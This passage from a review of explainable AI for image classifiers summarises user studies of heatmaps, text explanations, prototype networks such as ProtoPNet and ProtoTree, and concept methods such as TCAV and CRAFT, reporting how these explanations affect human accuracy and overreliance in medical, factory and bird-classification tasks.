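When the classifier was right and the explanation was among the better half, or the classifier was wrong and the explanation was among the worse half, participants made about 84% of their decisions correctly with a heatmap and text together, 79% with the heatmap alone, and 77% with text alone or no explanation. Only the combination was clearly better than no explanation. A poor explanation could therefore be useful. In one case, the classifier wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed, and the unconvincing explanations helped participants see the mistake.

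Heatmaps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation when their quality did not match the correctness of the classifier's suggestion. In one such case, the classifier wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanations led participants to agree. In another, the suggestion was right, but a poor explanation led participants to reject it.

Text explanations were more persuasive than heatmaps, whatever the quality of the text. When the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps alone and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Yet participants ranked text first and heatmaps last, below having no explanation. Kayser and colleagues conclude that text alone leads to overreliance and that a heatmap can counteract this. The second conclusion is less certain, because adding a heatmap did not significantly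 improve overall accuracy and several comparisons only just reached significance.

Two trials with chest X-rays used a simpler kind of picture, in which a human expert had marked the relevant area. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube et al., 2023) compared advice with and without these marks. According to AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, physicians in internal and emergency medicine diagnosed significantly better with the marks, while radiologists showed only a slight, non-significant improvement. The study's title specifies that the benefit is for correct advice, so the result doesn't show that the marks would help anyone reject a mistake.

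The other trial, with 220 physicians in the United States, included wrong advice but had no group without explanations. Half the explanations were boxes around the relevant area, and the rest were comparison X-rays showing typical cases of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When the advice was wrong, they were correct in 23.6% of cases with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also decided faster and agreed with the advice more readily when shown boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. Radiologists had drawn the boxes and chosen the comparison images to imitate a good system, so real heatmaps, which are often less precise, might have less influence.

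In dermatology, explanations that also name features of a mole have raised doctors' trust and confidence (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*). In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 2.8 points more accurate with such explanations than with a standard classifier's advice.

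### Circuit boards and lung lesions

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report the most favourable results for ordinary heatmaps in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They ran two preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and analysis rules in advance. In each, specialists did a task from their own field and were randomly assigned to see either a classifier's score alone or the score with a heatmap.

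The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, where 48 workers inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective, for example because a component was missing, wrong or faulty. The classifier gave each board a score from 0 to 100, and the workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. These lesions are often small and easy to overlook.

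Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defective items that people caught and the share of sound items that they passed. Someone who approves everything scores 50%, however rare the defects are.

| | Workers: score only | Workers: with heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
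| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for workers and 4.7 for radiologists, and both gains were significant. Workers took about five seconds per board and radiologists about ten seconds per X-ray, with or without heatmaps.

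In the factory, workers with heatmaps followed more of the classifier's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones than workers who saw only its score. On average, they each found about three more of the 28 defective boards. With heatmaps, workers' balanced accuracy was slightly higher than the 95.6% the classifier achieved alone, while workers with only the score did much worse than the classifier.

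The radiologists, by contrast, found no more lesions with heatmaps, so their whole gain must have come from correctly judging more X-rays healthy. Their balanced accuracy and detection rate imply that the share of healthy X-rays they judged correctly rose from 2 × 79.1 − 90.4 = 67.8% to 2 × 83.8 − 90.4 = 77.2%. That is about ten false alarms per radiologist on the 43 healthy X-rays, down from about fourteen. The reduction is useful because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary scan.

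But radiologists with heatmaps also overruled fewer of the wrong predictions. Like the lay people who saw nearest neighbours of dogs, they seem to have become more willing to agree with a classifier that was usually right. Senoner and colleagues attribute the gains in both experiments to specialists following right predictions and overruling wrong ones, but the radiologists' results only support the claim that they followed right predictions.

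The evidence on wrong predictions is thin. The classifiers' published accuracy implies that each was wrong on about five images, missing two defective or diseased ones and flagging three sound ones. The ten-point advantage of heatmaps in the factory is therefore a difference of half a board per worker on average, and the seven-point disadvantage among radiologists is a third of an X-ray each.

Everyone in both experiments worked with the classifier, so the effect of the score itself is unknown. The score may have been confusing, since 85 sounds nearly perfect but counts as suspicious. Heatmaps may have helped partly by making the score easier to interpret, and a plain label of "defective" or "faultless" might have reduced the difference between participants with and without heatmaps.

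The radiologists' result also conflicts with that of Sayres and colleagues, whose heatmaps made doctors less accurate on healthy eyes. The two groups started with very different false-positive rates. The ophthalmologists wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the eyes without moderate or worse disease when they worked alone, so heatmaps had little room to lower that rate. The radiologists flagged nearly a third of the healthy X-rays when they saw only the score, and a map with nothing alarming on it could have reassured them.

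### A defect that can be checked

Heatmaps suit circuit boards unusually well. The factory's maps marked where a board differed from a faultless one. If a component is missing, a worker can see the gap at the highlighted place and reject the board without having to trust the classifier. If the classifier has reacted to dust, which Senoner and colleagues mention as a possible cause of errors, the worker can see this and approve the board. Without a map, a worker who sees a low score has only a few seconds to search the whole board.

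In such a task, the heatmap shows people where to look, and they need to understand very little about the classifier to use it. If this explains why heatmaps helped the factory workers, they should help lay people too. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task on Mechanical Turk, where heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the share of defects found by 11.3 points, nearly the same gains as among the factory workers. The benefit therefore did not depend on specialist knowledge.

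The laser scars in the retinopathy study fit this account, because doctors often overlook them but can presumably confirm them once they look in the right place. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* also fits. It interviewed radiologists who used a system for staging cancer, which means judging how far it has spread. One type of explanation let the radiologists detect errors by checking individual lesions, but did not let them evaluate how the system had arrived at the stage.

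Most of the diagnoses in the less favourable studies are hard to confirm by looking at one part of the image. Pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud the lungs on an X-ray, so a doctor who looks at the highlighted area still has to decide what caused the clouding. A genetic condition may show in the proportions of a whole face. People had a similar difficulty with the two foxes, where they knew which region mattered but not what to conclude from it.

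Heatmaps do not always help with small abnormalities. Kayser and colleagues cite a study of lung nodules on chest X-rays in which maps of the nodules' location did not improve performance, and the radiologists in the second Senoner experiment found no more lesions with heatmaps than without them. A faint spot on an X-ray can remain ambiguous even after someone points to it, unlike an empty place on a circuit board. Heatmaps should help most when people tend to overlook a defect but can recognise it with certainty once they see it.

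The mammography result fits less well. The false recommendations misstated how suspicious a mammogram was. A radiologist cannot settle that by checking a location, yet the heatmaps halved the recommendations' influence. Either heatmaps can also help with judgements of degree, or altering the recommendations and fixing the order of the sessions produced much of the effect.

The circuit board and chest X-ray tasks also differ in their participants, classifiers and displays, any of which could affect the results. A direct test would give the same inspectors the same kind of heatmap for two sets of defects, one obvious once located and the other not. Even in the factory, a heatmap is little help with a defect the classifier has missed, because it may highlight nothing there. The worker then has to find the defect unaided, and may search less carefully after seeing a high score and a map with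 nothing highlighted.

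## Can people follow the comparisons that prototype networks make?

Prototype networks label a photograph by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training images. These comparisons determine the label, whereas a heatmap method analyses a finished network and does not affect its label. A person who can follow the comparisons should therefore know why the network chose its label.

### How ProtoPNet adds up similarities

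*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype network. Its convolutional layers turn a bird photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of up to 512 numbers that describes one patch of the photograph, and a prototype is a list of the same length. The network learns ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, or 2,000 in all. A later training step replaces each prototype with the closest list from a training image of the same species, so people can view the prototype as a patch of a real photograph.

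For a new photograph, the network measures the distance d between a prototype and each of the 49 cells, where d² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. It keeps the closest cell and converts the distance into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when d is zero. If d² is 0.02, the similarity is log(1.02 / 0.02), or about 3.9. If d² is 0.31, it is log(1.31 / 0.31), or about 1.4. An example from Chen and colleagues has scores close to these values. The head of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against one of Brewer's sparrow.

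Each class then receives a weighted sum of all the similarities:

score(class) = Σⱼ w(class, j) · similarity(j)

The weight starts at 1 for the class's own prototypes and at −0.5 for all others, and the last stage of training pushes most of the negative weights towards zero. A species' score is therefore roughly the sum of the similarity scores for its own ten prototypes. In another example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 and the wing 4.392, so with weights of 1 the two would add about 10.9 to the score for that species.

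### ProtoTree's yes-or-no decisions

Fully checking one ProtoPNet label would mean inspecting 2,000 comparisons. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) reduced this work by arranging about 200 prototypes in a decision tree. At each fork, the network, ProtoTree, finds the patch of the photograph closest to that fork's prototype and computes exp(−d), where d is the distance between them. This score is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The photograph goes right if the score is above 0.5 (d below about 0.69), which counts the prototype as present, and left if the prototype counts as absent.

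Each path through ProtoTree ends at a leaf that stands for a species. For instance, the tree classifies a bird with a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye as a scarlet tanager. A photograph passes through about eight forks on average and at most nine. ProtoTree was more accurate on birds than ProtoPNet, at 82.2% compared with 79.2%.

Chen and colleagues wrote that ProtoPNet has a "transparent reasoning process", and that explanation methods applied after training do not show how a network reaches its decisions. Nauta and colleagues called ProtoTree "fully simulatable", which would mean that a person could work out the label it gives an image by following its steps.

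These claims have some merit. One ProtoTree separated grey catbirds from black terns by the presence of a green leaf, and anyone who reads the tree can see this spurious cue. But to follow the steps, a person also has to reach the same answer as the network about whether a photograph contains a given prototype. Nauta and colleagues noticed that it was not always clear why their network rated a patch as highly similar to a prototype. Neither team tested people.

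### The HIVE studies

Kim and colleagues used HIVE, a set of tasks that work for different kinds of explanation. They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, 950 people in all. Besides ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, they tested Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that scores many small regions of the photograph separately for each class. BagNet displays each class's scores as a heatmap and predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so the heatmap is also part of the calculation.

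In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they picked the correct class from four explanations of the same photograph. With Grad-CAM and BagNet they also picked the class that they thought the classifier had chosen. Nobody saw the names of the predicted classes. These are the results for birds:

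| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct class picked, classifier right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Correct class picked, classifier wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Classifier's choice picked, classifier right | 69.2% | 50.4% | not tested | not tested |
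| Classifier's choice picked, classifier wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | not tested | not tested |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet did best, as people accepted its wrong predictions about 20 points less often than its right ones, compared with five points for Grad-CAM and three for ProtoTree. Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance to confirmation bias, in which an explanation leads people to believe the prediction it supports. That is plausible, but no group judged predictions without explanations, and some people may accept most of what a computer proposes even without an explanation.

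In the distinction task, guessing would be correct 25% of the time. People using Grad-CAM did much better than that when the classifier was right, and much better than people using either prototype network. When the classifier was wrong, people using Grad-CAM found the correct species no more often than by guessing, but they identified the classifier's choice 53.6% of the time. The maps apparently showed which species the classifier had chosen but not whether that choice was correct.

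BagNet's results are surprising because anyone who could add up the colours in its maps would always know which class it had chosen. Participants identified that class for only half of the photographs BagNet classified correctly and 30% of those it got wrong, probably because the four maps looked too much alike.

Kim and colleagues repeated the Grad-CAM and BagNet tests on ImageNet photographs. Participants accepted 55.2% of wrong predictions with Grad-CAM and 64.4% with BagNet. With Grad-CAM, they picked the correct class 51.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 38.4% and 26.0% with BagNet. Telling participants what the photograph showed did not help, and their scores on correctly classified photographs fell slightly, to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and 34.8% with BagNet.

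### Where people lost the thread of the tree

The ProtoTree in these studies had 511 forks and up to ten decisions per photograph, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests. Kim and colleagues therefore showed participants all but the last two of the network's decisions and let them make those two themselves, by judging whether each prototype was present. The two decisions led to one of four species.

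The network had classified these photographs correctly, so the right answer was also the network's label, and the task comes close to a direct test of the claim that people can simulate ProtoTree. Participants succeeded 33.8% of the time. If both forks were equally hard, they chose correctly at each one about 58% of the time (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34). At that rate, a person would get eight forks in a row right about once in 77 attempts. The real success rate could be even lower, because Nauta and colleagues found that prototypes near the top of the tree were sometimes less clear than those near the leaves.

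Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple practice tree correctly, so the tree structure does not explain why they did poorly with ProtoTree. In another version of the agreement task, they went through ProtoTree's decisions and marked the first one they disagreed with. They correctly judged whether its predictions were right 52.8% of the time, which was no better than chance and close to the 53.6% in the original version.

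Participants misjudged the comparisons. They rated how similar each prototype was to the matching patch, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with ProtoTree's own scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Someone who judges a prototype absent when the network computes that it is present takes the wrong branch, even if they understand how decision trees work.

For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither of them significant. They interpret a negative correlation as agreement, presumably because rank 1 is the best match. The p-values are consistent with a calculation from only ten data points, one for each rank, and a test that small can easily miss a moderate correlation. The evidence that people and ProtoPNet disagree about similarity is therefore weaker than it is for ProtoTree.

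### What a comparison with chance leaves out

HIVE hides the class names, so people without explanations could only guess, and it compares participants' scores with the 25% expected from guessing. But a score above 25% doesn't necessarily show that participants followed the comparisons. ProtoPNet's prototypes are pieces of real photographs of each candidate species, so a participant could look through them for a bird of the right colour and ignore which patch the network had matched with which prototype.

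A better control would show the same pieces without the matches, much as Nguyen and colleagues did when they hid the boxes on their matched patches.

The ranking of the four methods is also uncertain, because each had its own classifier and display. ProtoTree's four options were neighbouring leaves, and Nauta and colleagues observed that the tree tends to put similar-looking species close together, so its participants may have had a harder choice than the others. Participants in the ProtoPNet studies scored lower than those in the Grad-CAM studies, although they took about twice as long (13.6 minutes compared with 6.9).

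People still liked having explanations. After learning their scores, they said they would prefer a classifier without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task such as naming birds, or 10.9 points for a high-risk one such as driving. Chen and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's design reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 points. That is less than the participants said they would give up for explanations, although their scores give little reason to think the explanations would help them catch errors.

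### A test with the scores left in

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that HIVE misrepresents how these networks work. ProtoPNet classifies an image using the similarity scores of prototypes from all classes together, whereas HIVE's participants saw the prototypes sorted by class and without scores. They also consider fine-grained similarity ratings unreliable, because people disagree about what each point on a scale means. Finally, they point out that the rectangles usually used to mark a prototype can cover much more of the photograph than the network responded to.

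Their own study used Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test. It covered ProtoTree, ProtoPNet and four of ProtoPNet's descendants. For comparison, it also included ACE, an algorithm that finds recurring image pieces but does not classify images. The researchers trained these on birds, cars and seven groups of cats and dogs from ImageNet, and outlined the exact area of strong response instead of drawing a rectangle around it.

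The workers did three tasks. In the first, they judged whether a prototype marked a relevant, identifying part of the animal or car. In the second, they judged whether a prototype and its matching patch showed the same thing. In both of these tasks they compared two items and could accept one, both or neither. In the third, they guessed the network's output from the ten prototypes with the highest similarity.

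| | Prototype accepted | Match accepted | Output guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |

The task behind the prototype networks' strong results in the last column was easy for reasons that have little to do with prototypes. Next to each prototype, workers saw its class number and its similarity as a percentage of the highest similarity. According to their instructions, the AI chooses based on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. Workers could ignore the photographs, count which class number appeared most often near the top of the list, and usually be right.

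Davoodi and colleagues had also removed every photograph that the network would have labelled differently using only its top ten prototypes. This excluded most photographs for ProtoPool, since only 12% of its decisions on birds stayed the same with ten prototypes. ProtoPool also shares each prototype among several classes, so the workers saw three class numbers beside each one and could not simply count the prototypes for each class.

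The objection to HIVE is partly fair, because a real user of ProtoPNet would see the class names and the scores. But the user would only learn the network's label from counting them, and the network displays that label anyway. HIVE removed the count and tested whether people could use the comparisons, and most struggled.

The two studies agree about the comparisons themselves. Even for TesNet, whose prototypes people nearly always found sensible, workers accepted only 43% of the matches. The gap that Kim and colleagues had found with ratings and rectangles remained with simple accept-or-reject judgements and more precise outlines.

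Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of the output task because they thought HIVE's tasks suited it, and they cite HIVE as having found the tree structure interpretable. That is true of the practice tree, but people did little better than guessing with the real one.

### Why the network's matches look wrong

Davoodi and colleagues discovered a likely cause by accident. They trained TesNet on the seven ImageNet groups with a single prototype for each, and it still classified about 88% of the photographs correctly, although the prototypes hardly resembled the patches they matched. Such a network can recognize a wolf as long as the wolf's patch is closer to the wolf prototype than to the other six, even if the patch and the prototype don't look alike to a person. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta (2023) gives a related explanation, that the training objectives of earlier networks addressed interpretability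 only at the level of whole classes.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that similarity as the network computes it can differ greatly from similarity as people see it. They ran two experiments on ProtoPNet without human participants. In one, they changed the pixels of selected patches in correctly classified bird images by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. Before the change, the network matched a head prototype to the bird's head. Afterward, it matched the same prototype to the stomach, with an even higher score, and still gave the right label.

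The other experiment matters more in practice, because anyone is unlikely to tamper with a birdwatcher's photographs. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training images of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as could happen if a collection came from several sources. They then gave the trained network compressed and original versions of the same test photographs. The two versions looked almost identical, but the similarity scores were much lower for the originals.

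The network had learned to use traces of compression as a cue, but a person who looked at its explanation would see one wing matched with another and conclude that the wing mattered. Heatmaps have the same weakness when a cue has no clear location, but a prototype may be more misleading because it shows the viewer a specific and plausible reason. Hoffmann and colleagues present their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. Training on altered images made the network more robust but somewhat less accurate.

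### Evidence from outside the part

*Keeping Parts Honest* describes another problem, which affects prototype networks built on vision transformers. The numbers that describe one patch also carry information from every other patch. When the display matches a beak to a stored beak, the similarity may come from the wings or the background.

To measure this, the study tested each network on its explained regions one at a time, with the rest of the photograph removed. On birds, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 42.6% for a transformer version of ProtoPNet and from 82.5% to 0.7% for ProtoViT, a newer network. Retraining recovered only part of the loss. In the opposite test, which painted over a part and left the rest of the photograph intact, the ProtoPNet version still assigned the part 84% of its original evidence.

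The study's own classifier, IsoPartFormer, divides a bird into six parts and processes each one separately from the start. It compares each part and each pair of parts with learned prototypes. The label comes from an exact sum of these comparisons, and each comparison uses only the pixels of its own part or pair. Each part's contribution in the explanation had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, compared with at most 0.34 for the other networks.

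IsoPartFormer made no clear difference in the pilot study with 33 participants, which suggests that unfaithful comparisons are not the main obstacle for people. Each person did three trials per method in each of HIVE's two main tasks. PDiscoFormer, the fourth method, highlights parts without showing prototypes.

| | Correct species picked | Choice matched classifier's output | Right and wrong predictions told apart |
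|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |

The first two columns come from the same set of answers, in which people chose among four explanations, so chance is 25%. The last column comes from the agreement task and averages people's accuracy on correct and incorrect predictions, so chance is 50%. IsoPartFormer's lead in how often people picked the correct species was statistically significant only over PDiscoFormer. Its lead over ProtoViT in the second column is five answers out of 99. In the agreement task, people scored highest with Grad-CAM and close to chance with IsoPartFormer.

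Scoring the two outcomes separately is still the most useful feature of the study, because it shows what happened when the classifier was wrong. Going by the percentages, people using IsoPartFormer picked the classifier's mistaken species in 23 of 50 of these trials and the correct one in 15. With Grad-CAM, they picked the classifier's species in 14 and the correct one in 16. A more faithful explanation may therefore have made the classifier's output easier to guess and its errors more persuasive. The numbers are too small to be sure, and a larger study is under way.

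### Newer tests of prototypes

A 2025 survey, *This looks like what?*, notes that researchers do not yet regard part-prototype networks as a valuable alternative to post-hoc explanations of ordinary networks. Several newer projects have tried to make the prototypes easier to recognise. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users pointed out prototypes that mixed two things, sorted the patches into two groups, and judged whether the two resulting prototypes were more consistent. *ProDG* (2026) asked people to rate how much a computer-generated prototype looked like the photograph, and to choose which of several explanations fitted it best. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) learns parts such as wheels without class labels, and reports that a user study confirmed the parts are consistent across images.

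Such tests address the main weakness that HIVE and Davoodi and colleagues found. People cannot follow the comparison if they cannot tell what a prototype stands for. But recognising a wheel does not tell them how the network will classify the car. Only a test of prediction or decision-making would show whether clearer prototypes help people work that out.

Unlike a heatmap, a list of prototypes lets a person delete the bad ones. In the user study for *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), participants searched 1,509 prototypes for those that showed a coloured patch, a spurious cue planted in the training images. The researchers had identified 27 clear cases. They paid only participants who removed at least a tenth of these and no more than two sound prototypes, and rejected 20 submissions that didn't meet this standard. Coloured patches are easy to spot, and a developer can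 delete the prototypes that show them even if the network's similarity scores don't match their own sense of what looks alike.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a control group, which HIVE lacks, in its study of a simulated racing car. One group saw prototypes for each of the car's actions, and the other read that no explanation was available. The prototypes helped people anticipate when the car would fail but did not make them more confident overall. This task differs from bird classification because people already understand the few actions a driving program chooses among, such as steering or braking, whereas most participants could not tell apart the 200 species a bird classifier chooses among.

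## Do concept explanations tell people more than heatmaps?

A heatmap can show that a classifier relied on a fox's ears without showing whether their shape, size or colour mattered. Prototypes have a similar limitation, because people often cannot tell what a stored patch stands for. Researchers developed concept-based explanations to address this by presenting the property itself, such as stripes.

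### Three ways to explain with concepts

TCAV, the method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues proposed alongside their caption experiment, tests a concept that the user chooses. To test stripes, for example, the user collects pictures of stripes and a second set of random pictures. The network turns each picture into a list of activations, the numbers produced by the units in one layer. The computer then fits a flat boundary between the two sets of lists. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the stripes.

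For each zebra photograph, the computer works out the gradient of the zebra score y with respect to the activations and takes its dot product with v:

sensitivity = ∇y · v

In a toy layer with two units, a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because this is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "stripes" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the dot product is positive. If it is positive for 150 of 200 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 150 / 200 = 0.75.

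A score of 0.75 for stripes means that the concept has a positive effect on the "zebra" prediction in three-quarters of the zebra images. The score ignores the size of the effect, so it does not show that stripes supply three-quarters of the evidence for "zebra". It describes the class as a whole, not any single photograph. A direction fitted to meaningless pictures can also reach 0.75 by chance, so users need to compare the result with scores for random directions.

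Concept explanations also depend on the pictures used to define each concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed vectors for 32 concepts twice, using pictures from two different collections. The vectors were generally good at recognising their concepts, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The same network could therefore get different scores for "chair" depending on which pictures of chairs the user chose.

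TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of. Other methods discover concepts automatically, including CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, introduced. It starts with photographs that the classifier has given the same label and cuts them into crops. The network turns each crop into a list of activations, none of them negative, and the lists form the rows of a table A. CRAFT then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, also without negative numbers, that reproduce A as closely as possible:

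A ≈ U · Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop. Because no entries are negative, concepts can only be added together. The user sees each concept as a panel of the crops that contain the most of it and has to work out what those crops have in common. For the class "chain saw", the concepts seemed to include the engine, the blade, tree trunks and the jeans of the person holding the saw.

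To find out which concepts matter, CRAFT varies their strengths at random and records the classifier's score. A concept is important if the score still varies a lot when all the other concepts stay fixed. CRAFT can also draw a separate heatmap for each concept. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts appeared to be dirt and the ski trousers that people wear to clear snow. This explanation of the error is much more informative than a red patch over the astronaut.

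TCAV and CRAFT analyse a network that has already been trained, whereas a concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. One part of the model takes the photograph and gives each named concept, such as "black wing" or "hooked beak", a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A second part computes the label from these values alone. If the model gives a visible hooked beak a value of 0.1, a user can change it to 1, and the model recomputes the label. Researchers call this change an intervention.

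### Animals with a known right answer

With ordinary photographs, researchers may not know what a classifier uses, so they can't easily check people's answers about it. Participants also bring their own ideas, and in the cat and horse study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, some began to reason about riding equipment. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, therefore wrote a program that draws two kinds of artificial animal, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has a spine of four blocks and four more blocks for legs, with one pair of legs moved inwards in a Peeky and outwards in a Stretchy. The researcher controls the colour of the animal and the background, the animal's posture, and whether the blocks are cubes or spheres, and can make any of these correlate with one kind of animal.

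In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used this program for the most thorough test of discovered concepts on people. They planted two cues in the training images. When the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped the network decide. When the leg position was clear, Peekies had mostly cube-shaped blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones. The background and the posture were unrelated to the class.

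They then checked what the trained network had learned by changing one attribute at a time. Changing the legs flipped the label in 41.7% of images, the colour in 7.1%, and the block shape in 3.9%. Changing the background or posture sometimes flipped it too, but in no consistent direction. The right answer was therefore that legs, colour and block shape were relevant, and background and posture were not. Block shape was borderline, since bending the animal's body flipped almost as many labels (3.6%).

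Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people with academic degrees and assigned them at random to one of three displays, each with 50 images:

- a plain grid of images, sorted into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy according to the network's output
- counterfactual images, in which each row shows one animal gradually altered so that the network's output moves from one class to the other
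- discovered concepts, each shown as two rows of five images with the relevant region highlighted

The plain grid is the no-explanation baseline. In an earlier test of such a grid by Schuessler and colleagues, 83% of the 30 participants recognised that the legs mattered, but only 43% noticed a planted colour cue, which left room for improvement. A preliminary study by Sixt and colleagues had similar results, with 86% for the legs and 49% for colour.

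The counterfactual images depended on an unusual network that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of features z and computes its score as w · z + b. Adding αw to z, where α is a number, changes the score by exactly α(w · w). Running the network in reverse then turns the altered features back into an image, which shows the viewer how the original would look with a higher score.

Participants watched three short videos about the animals, machine learning and their type of display, and had to pass comprehension tests. They then judged each of the five attributes "relevant" or "irrelevant" to the network and explained their choice in writing. After removing people whose written answers showed carelessness or a serious misunderstanding, Sixt and colleagues analysed 192. These are the shares of correct judgements:

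| | Plain grid | Counterfactual images | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactual images and the plain grid was not significant. Counterfactual images did help people find the two features that influenced the network most, the legs and the colour. But they also led more people to think the background mattered. Its colour changed very slightly along each row, and 12 participants took this as evidence.

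People who saw concepts did much worse than those who saw the grid, and worse than the 50% they would have scored by guessing. The concepts seem to have misled them. More than 80% judged the background relevant, while fewer than half judged the legs relevant. The team excluded 21 of the 80 people in the concept group but only nine in the grid group. These exclusions probably did not cause the gap, because removing people who had misunderstood their display should have raised the concept group's score.

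### Colour and shape in the same place

Sixt and colleagues had predicted that concepts would do badly, because highlighting a region does not distinguish between features in the same place. If a concept highlights a round red animal, the viewer cannot tell whether the network responded to its shape, its color or the position of its legs. Highlighting a second animal helps only if it differs from the first in some of these features, and with ten images per concept the viewer may not find the right comparison. One participant expected the legs to stand out if they were relevant, but wrote that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted".

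Counterfactual images avoid this problem because they can change the animal from red to blue without moving it. In the plain grid, a viewer can compare many red and blue animals and see which ones the network classified as Stretchy. The colour cue has exceptions, and participants who expected every Stretchy to be red usually missed it. Those who expected Stretchies to be red more often, but not always, did better.

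Coarse highlighting may be a simpler explanation of the poor result for the background. The highlights came from a grid of 8 by 8 cells, so a region covering the animal would probably include some of the background too. People who took the highlighting literally could easily have concluded that the background mattered.

The concepts were also only weakly related to the network's score. Sixt and colleagues extracted ten and showed participants the five that correlated most with the score, but these correlations were only between 0.21 and 0.34, so even the strongest concept accounted for about 12% of the variation. Because the correlations were so weak, the team did not arrange the concept images by class, although they had arranged the grid images that way. Participants who saw concepts therefore lacked information about the network's output that many people in the grid group found useful.

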